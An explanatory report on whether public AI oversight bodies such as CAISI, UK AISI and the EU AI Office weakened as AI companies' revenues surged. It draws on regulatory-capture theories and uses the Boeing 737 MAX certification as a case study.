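# Weakening of AI safety regulators and oversight bodies during rapid commercial expansion

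## What AI oversight bodies do and what counts as weakening

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, monitors or regulates artificial intelligence. Several governments have set up such bodies since 2023, mainly to deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the same years, the companies that develop these models became very large. Critics in the United States and Europe argue that oversight has weakened, with public bodies losing money, staff, legal powers or independence just when the industry was growing fastest. Some oversight bodies, however, gained powers or money over the same period.

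### Three kinds of body

A testing institute evaluates AI models but cannot compel or penalise the companies that make them. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test models by agreement with the developer. Their staff look for dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and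 none found by CAISI.

A regulator has legal power to set rules, demand information or penalise firms. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can require documents from developers, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules.

General regulators also deal with AI in the course of other work. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that is much older than the AI industry. It can pursue a company for false claims about an AI product, as it would for false claims about a diet pill, but it is not responsible for testing frontier models.

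These differences affect how a body can weaken. A government can take almost everything from a testing institute without changing any laws. Usually only a legislature can remove a regulator's powers, although the regulator's leaders can leave them unused.

### Seven yardsticks

An oversight body can gain or lose ground in seven respects. Some of them are much easier to observe than others.

1. Mandate: what a law, an executive order or a minister's instruction tells the body to do. The form matters as much as the wording. Only a legislature can undo a mandate in statute, whereas CAISI's duties, as Transformer points out, have no statute behind them, so an administration can rewrite them by instruction.

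2. Legal powers to make rules, demand information or impose penalties. Powers on paper are a poor guide to use, since a regulator that stops opening cases keeps every power it had. A body with no powers can also matter. Transformer judges UK AISI more influential across its own government than CAISI, although neither can give a company an order.

3. Budget, with one-off money kept apart from yearly money. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer put the gap at almost six times. The two accounts agree once one sees that Transformer counted about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Either way the British institute has somewhere between $80 million and $90 million.

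4. Staff: how many, how skilled, and whether anyone permanently holds the top job. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, but Transformer also reports that many people rate CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Headcount alone would miss that. It would also miss the empty director's chair that the Associated Press reported in November 2026.

5. Independence from politicians and from industry. This is the hardest to observe, because pressure leaves few records. According to ABC News, two former officials, who would not give their names, said that CAISSI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. People disagree even about which way such a change points. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry; others think closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and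 money.

6. Access to models and to information about them. A voluntary arrangement lasts as long as the developer wants it to. Depth counts too: testers can learn more from a model with its safeguards switched off, or from the developer's own incident records, than from the product that customers use.

7. Freedom to publish. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Yet in October the institute and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. So it could still publish general advice. What it had lost was the freedom to publish what it found out about particular products, which is the part an outsider could not easily replace.

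Adding these yardsticks into a single score would be a mistake. An oversight body needs access and competent staff to detect a harm, but it needs legal powers or a government that listens to stop one, and a bigger budget does not replace either. One decision can also strengthen a body by one yardstick and weaken it by another, as the White House arrangement might if it reduced the institute's independence but brought it money.

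### Weakening or simplification

A change weakens an oversight body if the body loses the means to detect or stop a harm that it could detect or stop before. For example, a government might no longer require a company to check whether its hiring software rejects people because of their race. If the authority has no other way to find out, the change weakens oversight, even if the government calls it a simplification. Dropping a form that nobody reads, or letting a company file the same facts once instead of twice, does simplify the rules without weakening oversight.

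A March 2026 draft replacement for Colorado's AI law, the first comprehensive one in a US state, would have dropped mandatory impact assessments, annual reviews of AI systems and the duty to report algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to a legal commentary written that spring on Mondaq. These changes would have weakened oversight, because the attorney general would have lost the main means of finding out about discrimination. But the draft also covered more systems than the original law, including tools that merely score or rank people, and it gave people notice of adverse decisions and a right to ask for human review. Much of the work of detecting discrimination would have passed to the people the software had turned down, who each see only their own case and cannot spot a pattern across thousands of decisions.

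The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, is harder to classify. It postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already cover. The new dates became law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission and the member governments presented the delay as simplification to improve competitiveness. Civil society organisations called it a weakening under pressure from large technology companies and from American deregulation. According to the commentary on Mondaq, both descriptions are partly right, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

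It is sensible to measure a delay against the law as enacted, and so to count the Omnibus delay as a temporary weakening. Under a literal reading of the test it would not count, because the high-risk duties had not begun and no authority lost a means of detection that it was already using. That reading seems too lenient, since the legislature had promised those means by a fixed date and some harms that the authorities might have caught in the interval will now go unnoticed. The weakening is smaller if the authorities could have done little without the standards.

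The choice of baseline also affects how many cases count as weakening. Mondaq's commentary describes a worldwide "retrenchment" and includes Canada's AI bill, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025; a proposed EU directive on liability for AI harms, which the Commission withdrew a month later; and the absence of any AI bill in Britain. These are failures to strengthen oversight, since nobody had yet received the powers in question. The commentary's clearest case of a government removing a measure already in operation came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office.

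### How fast the industry has grown

The press usually reports AI sales as annualised revenue, or run rate, which is often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

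| Date | Company | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion | Company statement |
| December 2024 | Anthropic | $1 billion | Analyst firm |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | $9 billion | Analyst firm |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Almost $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Company's share prospectus |
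| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The best of these figures is Anthropic's for October 2026, which Khaleej Times took from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But it is still the company's own figure, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. Anthropic's two earlier figures come from Futurum Group. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its chief financial officer, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

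OpenAI's later figures need more caution. In autumn 2026 several outlets put its run rate near $70 billion, which Mills (2026) then corrected to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting, according to *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), a Reuters story in The Irish Times. Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and OpenAI does not, so comparing each company with its own past is safer than comparing the two. The November figure comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, OpenAI's sales had barely moved since September and were nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI trails internal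 fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

Quarterly revenue is a steadier guide. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's nearly tripled to $10 billion over the same year, but that comes from one unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times).

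Capital spending by the largest technology companies has grown more slowly, from a much higher base. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gave $410 billion for 2025. Fitzgerald added up the companies' guidance to investors for 2026 and got between $720 billion and $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counted five companies and got up to $828 billion. These totals are based on company statements, not leaks, but they include everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses.

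### Absolute and relative weakening

An oversight body weakens in absolute terms when it loses money, staff, powers, independence or the right to publish. It weakens in relative terms when it keeps what it had while the industry it oversees grows much larger. Relative weakening can happen without anyone deciding on it, and it does not appear in budget documents.

An oversight body's relative decline depends on what it is measured against. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1,200 percent in the year to September 2026, and its workforce grew by about 170 percent, to some 5,300 people, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A body whose budget and staff stayed level over that year would have shrunk to about a thirteenth of its former size relative to Anthropic's revenue and to a little over a third relative to the company's workforce.

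Comparing an oversight body's budget with developers' revenue is right for some purposes, because revenue pays for lobbyists, lawyers and the salaries that draw engineers away from government. But revenue is a poor measure of a tester's workload. A crash-test laboratory needs more money when manufacturers bring out more designs, and hardly any more when each design sells better. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in CAISI's yearly $10 million in about 80 minutes, but that does not show how many model evaluations $10 million will buy. Developer headcount, by contrast, probably understates how much the work to oversee has grown, since Anthropic attributes more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026 to Claude. Testers may be able to use the same tools, which would offset some of the gap.

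A clear case of weakening during a boom does not establish that the boom caused it. President Trump revoked the Biden order when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $1 billion and most of the growth was still to come. The timing fits a change of government better than a reaction to the industry's size, although governments also act on growth they hope for. If expansion alone were enough, oversight bodies should weaken wherever the same companies operate, and under governments of different parties. If elections matter more, the losses should cluster after them and differ from country to country.

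Commercial expansion may cause oversight bodies to weaken, for instance through regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Both may instead result from something else, such as a change of government. The pattern may also be weaker than it looks if one excludes the bills that never passed and counts the bodies that gained powers.

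## Theories of why regulators weaken, or strengthen, when an industry booms

Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why regulators so often end up helping the companies they regulate. Few of them wrote about booms, but nearly all of their theories imply something about what happens when an industry grows quickly, and the theories disagree. One of the best known predicts that a boom shifts regulation towards the public's interests, and another predicts that an industry with enough political power will ask for more regulation.

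### Ageing agencies and fading attention

*Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), an early account by the political scientist Marver Bernstein, describes four stages in the life of American commissions such as the one that regulated the railways. During gestation, people whom an industry has harmed campaign for a law, sometimes for decades. In its youth, the commission is keen but inexperienced. It faces companies with better lawyers, and many of its supporters drift away because they think they have won. In maturity, it settles into procedure and starts to worry about the industry's health. In old age, it mainly protects the companies, and legislators lose interest in funding it.

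Bernstein's theory considers only a regulator's age, not how fast the industry is growing, so it fits AI badly. CAISI was still young when it lost the freedom to publish its findings, and Bernstein would have expected the industry's influence to grow much later. His point about supporters leaving once a law has passed does apply to AI.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, offers a theory of why public interest in a problem fades. An event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Then they learn what they would have to give up to solve it, which often includes things that many of them enjoy. Interest fades, and another problem takes its place. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others. He also noted that the agencies and programmes founded during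 the enthusiastic phase usually outlast it.

Something close to Downs's alarmed phase occurred in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was gambling with people's lives. His post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column. The column suggests that groups with financial ties to Anthropic's investors helped to spread the post, but Downs's cycle would run the same way whoever started it. Downs's theory does not settle whether a boom would shorten the cycle, since more people use and profit from AI each year, or lengthen it, which could happen if the industry keeps producing alarming news.

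### Industries that seek regulation

Bernstein and Downs assumed that regulation begins because the public wants it. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

Stigler began with the ways a state can help an industry. It can give the industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fix prices. Cash attracts new companies that take a share of it, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

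Voters put up with this because a few companies each gain a great deal, while millions of people each lose too little to make it worth finding out what happened. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion or more a year, yet an ordinary voter had no reason to study them. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, and cannot win office on the votes of people who mildly dislike such subsidies.

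In a short passage on industry size, Stigler wrote that a larger industry seeks more from government and provokes more opposition, so it pays more for legislation. But he thought this cost probably rises more slowly than the industry grows. If so, political favours become cheaper relative to their value when an industry booms. He offered no test of this conjecture.

Under Stigler's theory, a booming industry should therefore get more regulation, of a kind that keeps rivals out. An oversight body that loses its staff or its right to publish is instead a case of what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has called "corrosive capture", in which companies push regulation below the level that the law intended or the public interest would justify. Stigler's reasoning about votes extends easily to corrosive capture, because laxer safety rules also have concentrated gains and scattered victims.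 But it does not predict whether an industry will prefer laxer rules or rules that keep rivals out.

In Stigler's account, industries can also fail to get the regulation they want when the people it would hurt are organised. Vets sell to livestock farmers, who know what a vet costs, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. Similarly, the railways got Texas and Louisiana to limit trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but to allow 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, however, weight limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks. A fast-growing AI industry creates such organised opponents, for instance in professions whose work the software can do.

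Stigler's theory has drawn several criticisms. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues more simply that Stigler overclaims. Stigler's own concession that his regressions on the licensing of eleven occupations were "not robust" supports this criticism. Within a decade of his article, the federal government also deregulated airlines and trucking, two of his main examples of industries that regulation protected, which his theory had given little reason to expect.

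### Votes against profits

The economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into mathematics in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), and in doing so changed its conclusion. His regulator wants political support, M, which depends on the price p that consumers pay and the profit π that the industry earns. Profit depends in turn on the price, so π = f(p). The regulator picks the price at which

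M_p + M_π · f_p = 0.

Here M_p, which is negative, is the change in support when the price rises slightly. M_π, which is positive, is the change in support when profit rises slightly, and f_p is the extra profit from a slight price rise. The regulator raises the price until a further rise would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain through higher profits.

This rules out complete capture in ordinary cases. At the price a monopolist would choose, a further rise adds no profit, so f_p is zero, but consumers still resent it. The regulator therefore sets a lower price, unless it gives no weight to consumers' resentment.

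Peltzman concluded that regulation leans towards consumers in expansions and towards producers in depressions, which contradicts the common view that rules get looser as an industry gets richer. When demand booms, profits rise even if the regulator does nothing. Peltzman assumed that each extra dollar of profit adds less political support for the regulator than the one before, so the regulator can gain more support by giving some of the windfall to consumers. In a slump, profits fall and the regulator gains more by protecting producers.

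The prediction may not hold when the model is applied to AI safety instead of prices. An AI regulator mostly decides how much risk to allow, so permitted risk replaces price, and expected harm to the public replaces the consumer's bill. A boom then has two opposite effects. Because profits are already high, it lowers M_π, which favours the public. It also raises f_p, because each relaxation of the rules is worth more money. A rule that kept all of Anthropic's products off the market for a month would have cost the company $750 million in sales at its run rate at the end of 2025, and $6.75 billion at its October 2026 run rate. If the second effect is larger, Peltzman's condition implies weaker rules in a boom.

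Fast-growing AI companies can also lose money. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion. In a model based on profits, it is unclear whether such an industry is in an expansion or a depression. A legislator might well treat it as a young industry that needs protection.

### Influence without a request

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business can influence government without campaign contributions, because governments depend on companies to invest and create jobs. Officials in a market economy cannot order companies to do this and can only offer inducements. They therefore consider how business will react before they propose anything, and drop ideas that might frighten investors, even if no company asks them to. This influence would leave no trace in lobbying records.

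Lindblom's theory implies that governments become more careful about regulating an industry as its share of national investment grows. By that reasoning, the AI industry should have gained influence since 2024, because the largest technology companies' capital spending is on course to roughly triple by the end of 2026. The theory also suggests that a government that hosts the data centres, or hopes to, should be more cautious than one that has little investment to lose. It explains change over time poorly, because governments always depend on business investment, yet they pass strict laws in some years and repeal them in others.

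Capture through information is a narrower and more precise idea. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a company, an agency that monitors it, and a legislature that relies on the agency's reports. The company knows its own costs, and if they are low, it earns easy profits for as long as the legislature believes they are high. Sometimes the agency learns the truth, and the company then has a reason to reward it for silence, perhaps with the prospect of jobs later. To prevent this, the legislature can pay the agency more for reporting than the company would pay for silence, or change the company's operating terms so that the secret is worth less.

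In a boom, the secret becomes more valuable while public pay scales stay the same, so the first defence becomes more expensive. For AI, the secret might be a dangerous ability that testers noticed or an accident in training. The model assumes that the agency can discover the secret, but a testing institute that depends entirely on the developer's permission may be unable to.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described nearly the reverse problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American courts expect agencies to deal with every serious objection to a proposed rule. Companies can exploit this, without hiding anything, by submitting enormous quantities of technical material. The agency's staff spend their time answering it, and consumer groups, which cannot afford to read it all, give up. A company can produce more material as its revenue grows, while the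 agency's staff may not grow at all, so this is one way that relative weakening leads to weaker rules. It applies only to regulators that write rules, which CAISI does not.

In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which Carpenter edited with the historian David Moss, James Kwak argued that bank supervision can become lax without bribery or overwork, because regulators tend to accept the views of people whom they see as their own sort, whose status they admire, or whom they know socially. A boom raises an industry's status and makes its people look clever. This kind of influence is hard to prove, because a regulator who gives way to a good argument looks just like one who gives way to an impressive person, unless someone can show afterwards that the argument was bad.

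Both mechanisms seem likely to be strong in AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that capture need not be corrupt and often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies. He expects it especially in complex technical fields, where regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise. Frontier AI is an extreme case because, as Ball says, researchers do not fully understand how the systems work, and officials who cannot check a claim independently have to rely on someone else's judgment.

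### Regulatory cycles in finance

The common view that regulators weaken during booms has its best historical support in banking and stock markets. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, examined ten famous financial booms, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American and European crises of the 2000s. Governments generally loosened rules or supervision during the boom, often while subsidising credit, and tightened them after the crash. After the South Sea crash, for example, Parliament enforced the Bubble Act, which prohibited joint-stock companies without its explicit approval. It repealed the Act in 1825, under intense lobbying and at the height of the next bubble. The Swedish banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions explain why.

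Regulators' requests for more power have sometimes backfired. During the boom of the late 1990s, Brooksley Born, who headed the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed regulating privately traded derivatives. The administration instead rushed through a bill that protected this market from her agency, and she resigned.

Dagher drew his sample mainly from an established list of history's great bubbles, however, and each of his booms ended in a crash. The sample therefore cannot show how often governments loosen rules in booms that end quietly, or how often they prevent a crash by not loosening them. Looser rules also helped to fuel the booms, so cause and effect run in both directions. Dagher acknowledges that regulation is hard to quantify and that the data are limited.

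A companion paper, *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), offers a mechanism by modelling a politician who limits how much risk banks may take. Limited liability tempts bankers to take too much, because others bear part of the losses. Voters cannot judge complicated financial products, so they must rely on the politician. Only competent politicians know how large the losses would be if investments failed. Voters prefer competence but cannot observe it directly.

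A competent politician therefore has a reason to show that she knows the level of risk. She loosens the rules further than she thinks best when the risk is low, and tightens them too far when it is high. Either way, regulation exaggerates the public mood. Political polarisation makes this worse. When polarisation is low, incompetent politicians have a strong incentive to imitate competent ones, and both types are more likely to choose the rule that would be best given what the public knows. The paper's explanation does not require lobbying, but is compatible with it.

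*Political Booms, Financial Crises* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Governments that care about their reputation find it politically damaging to restrain a boom, even when a crash is likely without restraint. In emerging markets, a one-standard-deviation increase in a government's popularity roughly doubled the probability of a banking crisis.

These models apply only partly to AI. The competent politician in the model knows the size of bank losses, but no politician knows how much harm a frontier AI model could do, although boldness about AI may still pass for expertise. The bigger difference is that in finance the boom is itself the danger. In a banking bust, people lose deposits and homes, and voters then demand bank regulation. An AI boom could end in a fall in share prices without any safety accident, and the public might then demand protection for investors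 rather than tests of AI models. A serious accident could also happen while sales were still rising.

### A worked illustration

A toy model, which comes from no published work, shows where the disagreement lies. Let s be the strictness of oversight, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest possible). A politician chooses s to maximise

a√s − bRs,

where a is public attention to the industry's risks, b is the weight the politician gives to the industry's wishes, and R is the size of the industry. The square root means that the first bits of strictness please the public most. The second term means that strictness costs more when the industry is larger.

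At the best choice, a little more strictness brings as much as it costs, so a/(2√s) = bR. Rearranging gives

s = (a/2bR)²,

with 1 as the upper limit. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and R = 1. Then s is 1. If the industry doubles and nothing else changes, s drops to 0.25. If public attention doubles as well, s returns to 1.

The result therefore depends on whether attention keeps pace with the industry. If attention rises by half while the industry doubles, s ends at about 0.56. If attention faded during a boom, in the way Downs describes, s would fall both because the industry grew and because attention dropped. The formula is far too sensitive to use as a forecast. If attention stayed constant, a twelvefold rise in R, roughly the growth in Anthropic's quarterly revenue in a year, would reduce s to 1/144.

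It also leaves out Peltzman's point by assuming that an extra dollar for the industry always matters equally to the politician. If instead each doubling of profits counts the same, however rich the industry already is, and profits are R(1 − s), the politician maximises a√s + b log R + b log(1 − s). The industry's size, R, appears in a separate term from s, so doubling it does not change the best s. If extra profits lose their political value even faster than that, a boom makes oversight stricter. A forecast of weaker regulators therefore depends on two uncertain assumptions, that attention lags behind the industry and that the political value of extra profits does not fall too quickly.

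### The fear of a strong regulator

Several critics of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from Stigler. They worry more about a powerful oversight body serving the biggest developers and shutting out everyone else than about oversight bodies weakening.

The most concrete version is about fixed costs. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes Peltzman's later argument that even useful safety rules can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. By his account, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Townhall applies this argument to AI, saying that a large developer can easily absorb the cost of audits and a start-up cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. It was criticizing an essay by Dario Amodei,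 Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for mandatory transparency and third-party audits.

Both conservative and left-leaning publications have carried objections to AI companies shaping their own regulation. Carney (2026) argued in the conservative Washington Examiner article *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the companies don't need to capture regulations they created. In the left-leaning New Republic article *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wanted AI regulated but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

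Legislators can partly address this problem by writing laws that cover only the largest developers, so that the fixed costs fall on incumbents and spare start-ups. But Ball warns that a threshold that covers only frontier developers today will cover much smaller companies in a few years, because the technology gets cheaper so fast. He would rather regulate the few leading companies themselves than models above a certain size. Even then, a rival will become subject to the rules just as it grows large enough to threaten the incumbents.

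The critics disagree about who would capture a regulator. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape any law written specifically for AI, because they are the best organised group. A strong regulator would then protect the AI industry from competition. He would rely mainly on general law, such as the law of fraud and of liability for harm, which judges can apply to new products. Ball says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is more worried about the professions that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers. A central regulator would give them a single place to press for restrictions that hold the AI industry back, such as requiring a licensed human to review whatever the software produces.

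Under Stigler's theory, an oversight body can gain budget, staff and legal powers and still be captured by the industry it regulates. For example, a government might set up a well-funded agency to license frontier models, and the agency might use its powers mainly to keep new developers out. Assessing a particular body therefore requires looking at how it uses its resources and powers, as well as whether they have grown.

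Ball's alternative is private governance, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He was inspired by the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. In their version, governments set the outcomes they want, and companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

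Ball gives several practical reasons for private oversight. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and companies may be reluctant to share commercial secrets with a body that could use the information against them. He also argues that Congress underfunds even work it supports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan backing but old computer systems and too little money for the job. He thinks philanthropists would fund private overseers generously.

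But companies and donors can capture private overseers too. If several certifiers compete for developers' business, the lenient ones have an advantage, and Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. His generous donors could also cause trouble. Amodei's essay named METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside AI companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that METR was too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent, according to a Townhall column. The column's case rests on shared donors and investors, which are grounds for suspicion but do not show that METR has ever softened a finding.

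The liability protection in Ball's scheme would make capture more harmful. People harmed by a negligent developer may ordinarily be able to sue, but a developer with a captured certifier could escape some of those lawsuits as well as strict oversight. Much would then depend on the government office that authorises certifiers and can dismiss them. Congress could underfund that office, itself a public oversight body, as easily as it has underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security.

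## What inquiries found after disasters in aviation, offshore drilling and banking

An industry's influence on its regulator is hard to observe as it happens. After a disaster, official investigators can sometimes obtain emails, staff surveys and meeting notes that outsiders never see. American investigators did so after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2008 financial crisis. Each time, most of them concluded that a regulator had become weaker relative to the industry in the years before. Their evidence that this weakness contributed to the disaster was much stronger in some cases than in others.

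### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The fullest account of the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after investigating for 18 months and collecting about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others.

Orders for fuel-efficient aircraft boomed between 2010 and 2018, although the number of commercial flights in the United States hardly changed. In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing the next spring that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft, which one analyst expected to cost about $10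 billion. It decided instead to put new engines on the existing 737, for about $3 billion. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it.

The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up, which made the nose more likely to pitch upwards in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

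For more than 50 years, the FAA has relied on delegation, letting manufacturers' own employees carry out checks on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do this too, because the people who design an aircraft know it best. Previously, these engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing could appoint and manage them itself. Boeing came to have about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives", who dealt with the FAA's specialists through company managers. The change spared the FAA many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach anyone there.

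In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, nearly 90 percent, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020). A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had at first kept the review of the safety documents on MCAS for itself and later delegated it to Boeing.

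The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees by the panel's count and 42 by the inspector general's. Only six of its 24 engineers were senior, and it had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The office was small for its workload, which is evidence of relative weakening, but these figures do not show that anyone cut its staff.

The FAA kept its legal powers but used them gently. In 2015, it settled a series of enforcement cases against Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if the company broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not asked for the extra money.

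The industry and Congress pressed for more delegation. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with manufacturers on problems in its certification process. A Boeing employee and Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, co-chaired the committee that advised the FAA on how to do this. Bahrami later joined the aerospace industry's trade association, then returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. Such movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees is known as the revolving door.

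In 2015, unions representing the FAA's own staff told congressional auditors that the agency already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee the existing representatives. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut its engineers' part in certification oversight by 60 percent. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company under heavy financial pressure to always judge its own products correctly. The unions had jobs to protect, but they wrote this before either 737 MAX crash, so they cannot have been influenced by hindsight.

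The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which widened delegation further, came into force just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. It required the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The New York Times later reported that Boeing had lobbied for the change. The Act also created an FAA office to oversee delegation and a panel of experts to review it. The Act is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but it cannot have contributed to the crashes, because the FAA had certified the aircraft 19 months earlier.

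The House committee concluded that the crashes were partly the result of "regulatory capture" and that too much delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. Its best evidence concerns information that Boeing's representatives had but the FAA lacked. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no sign that any of them did.

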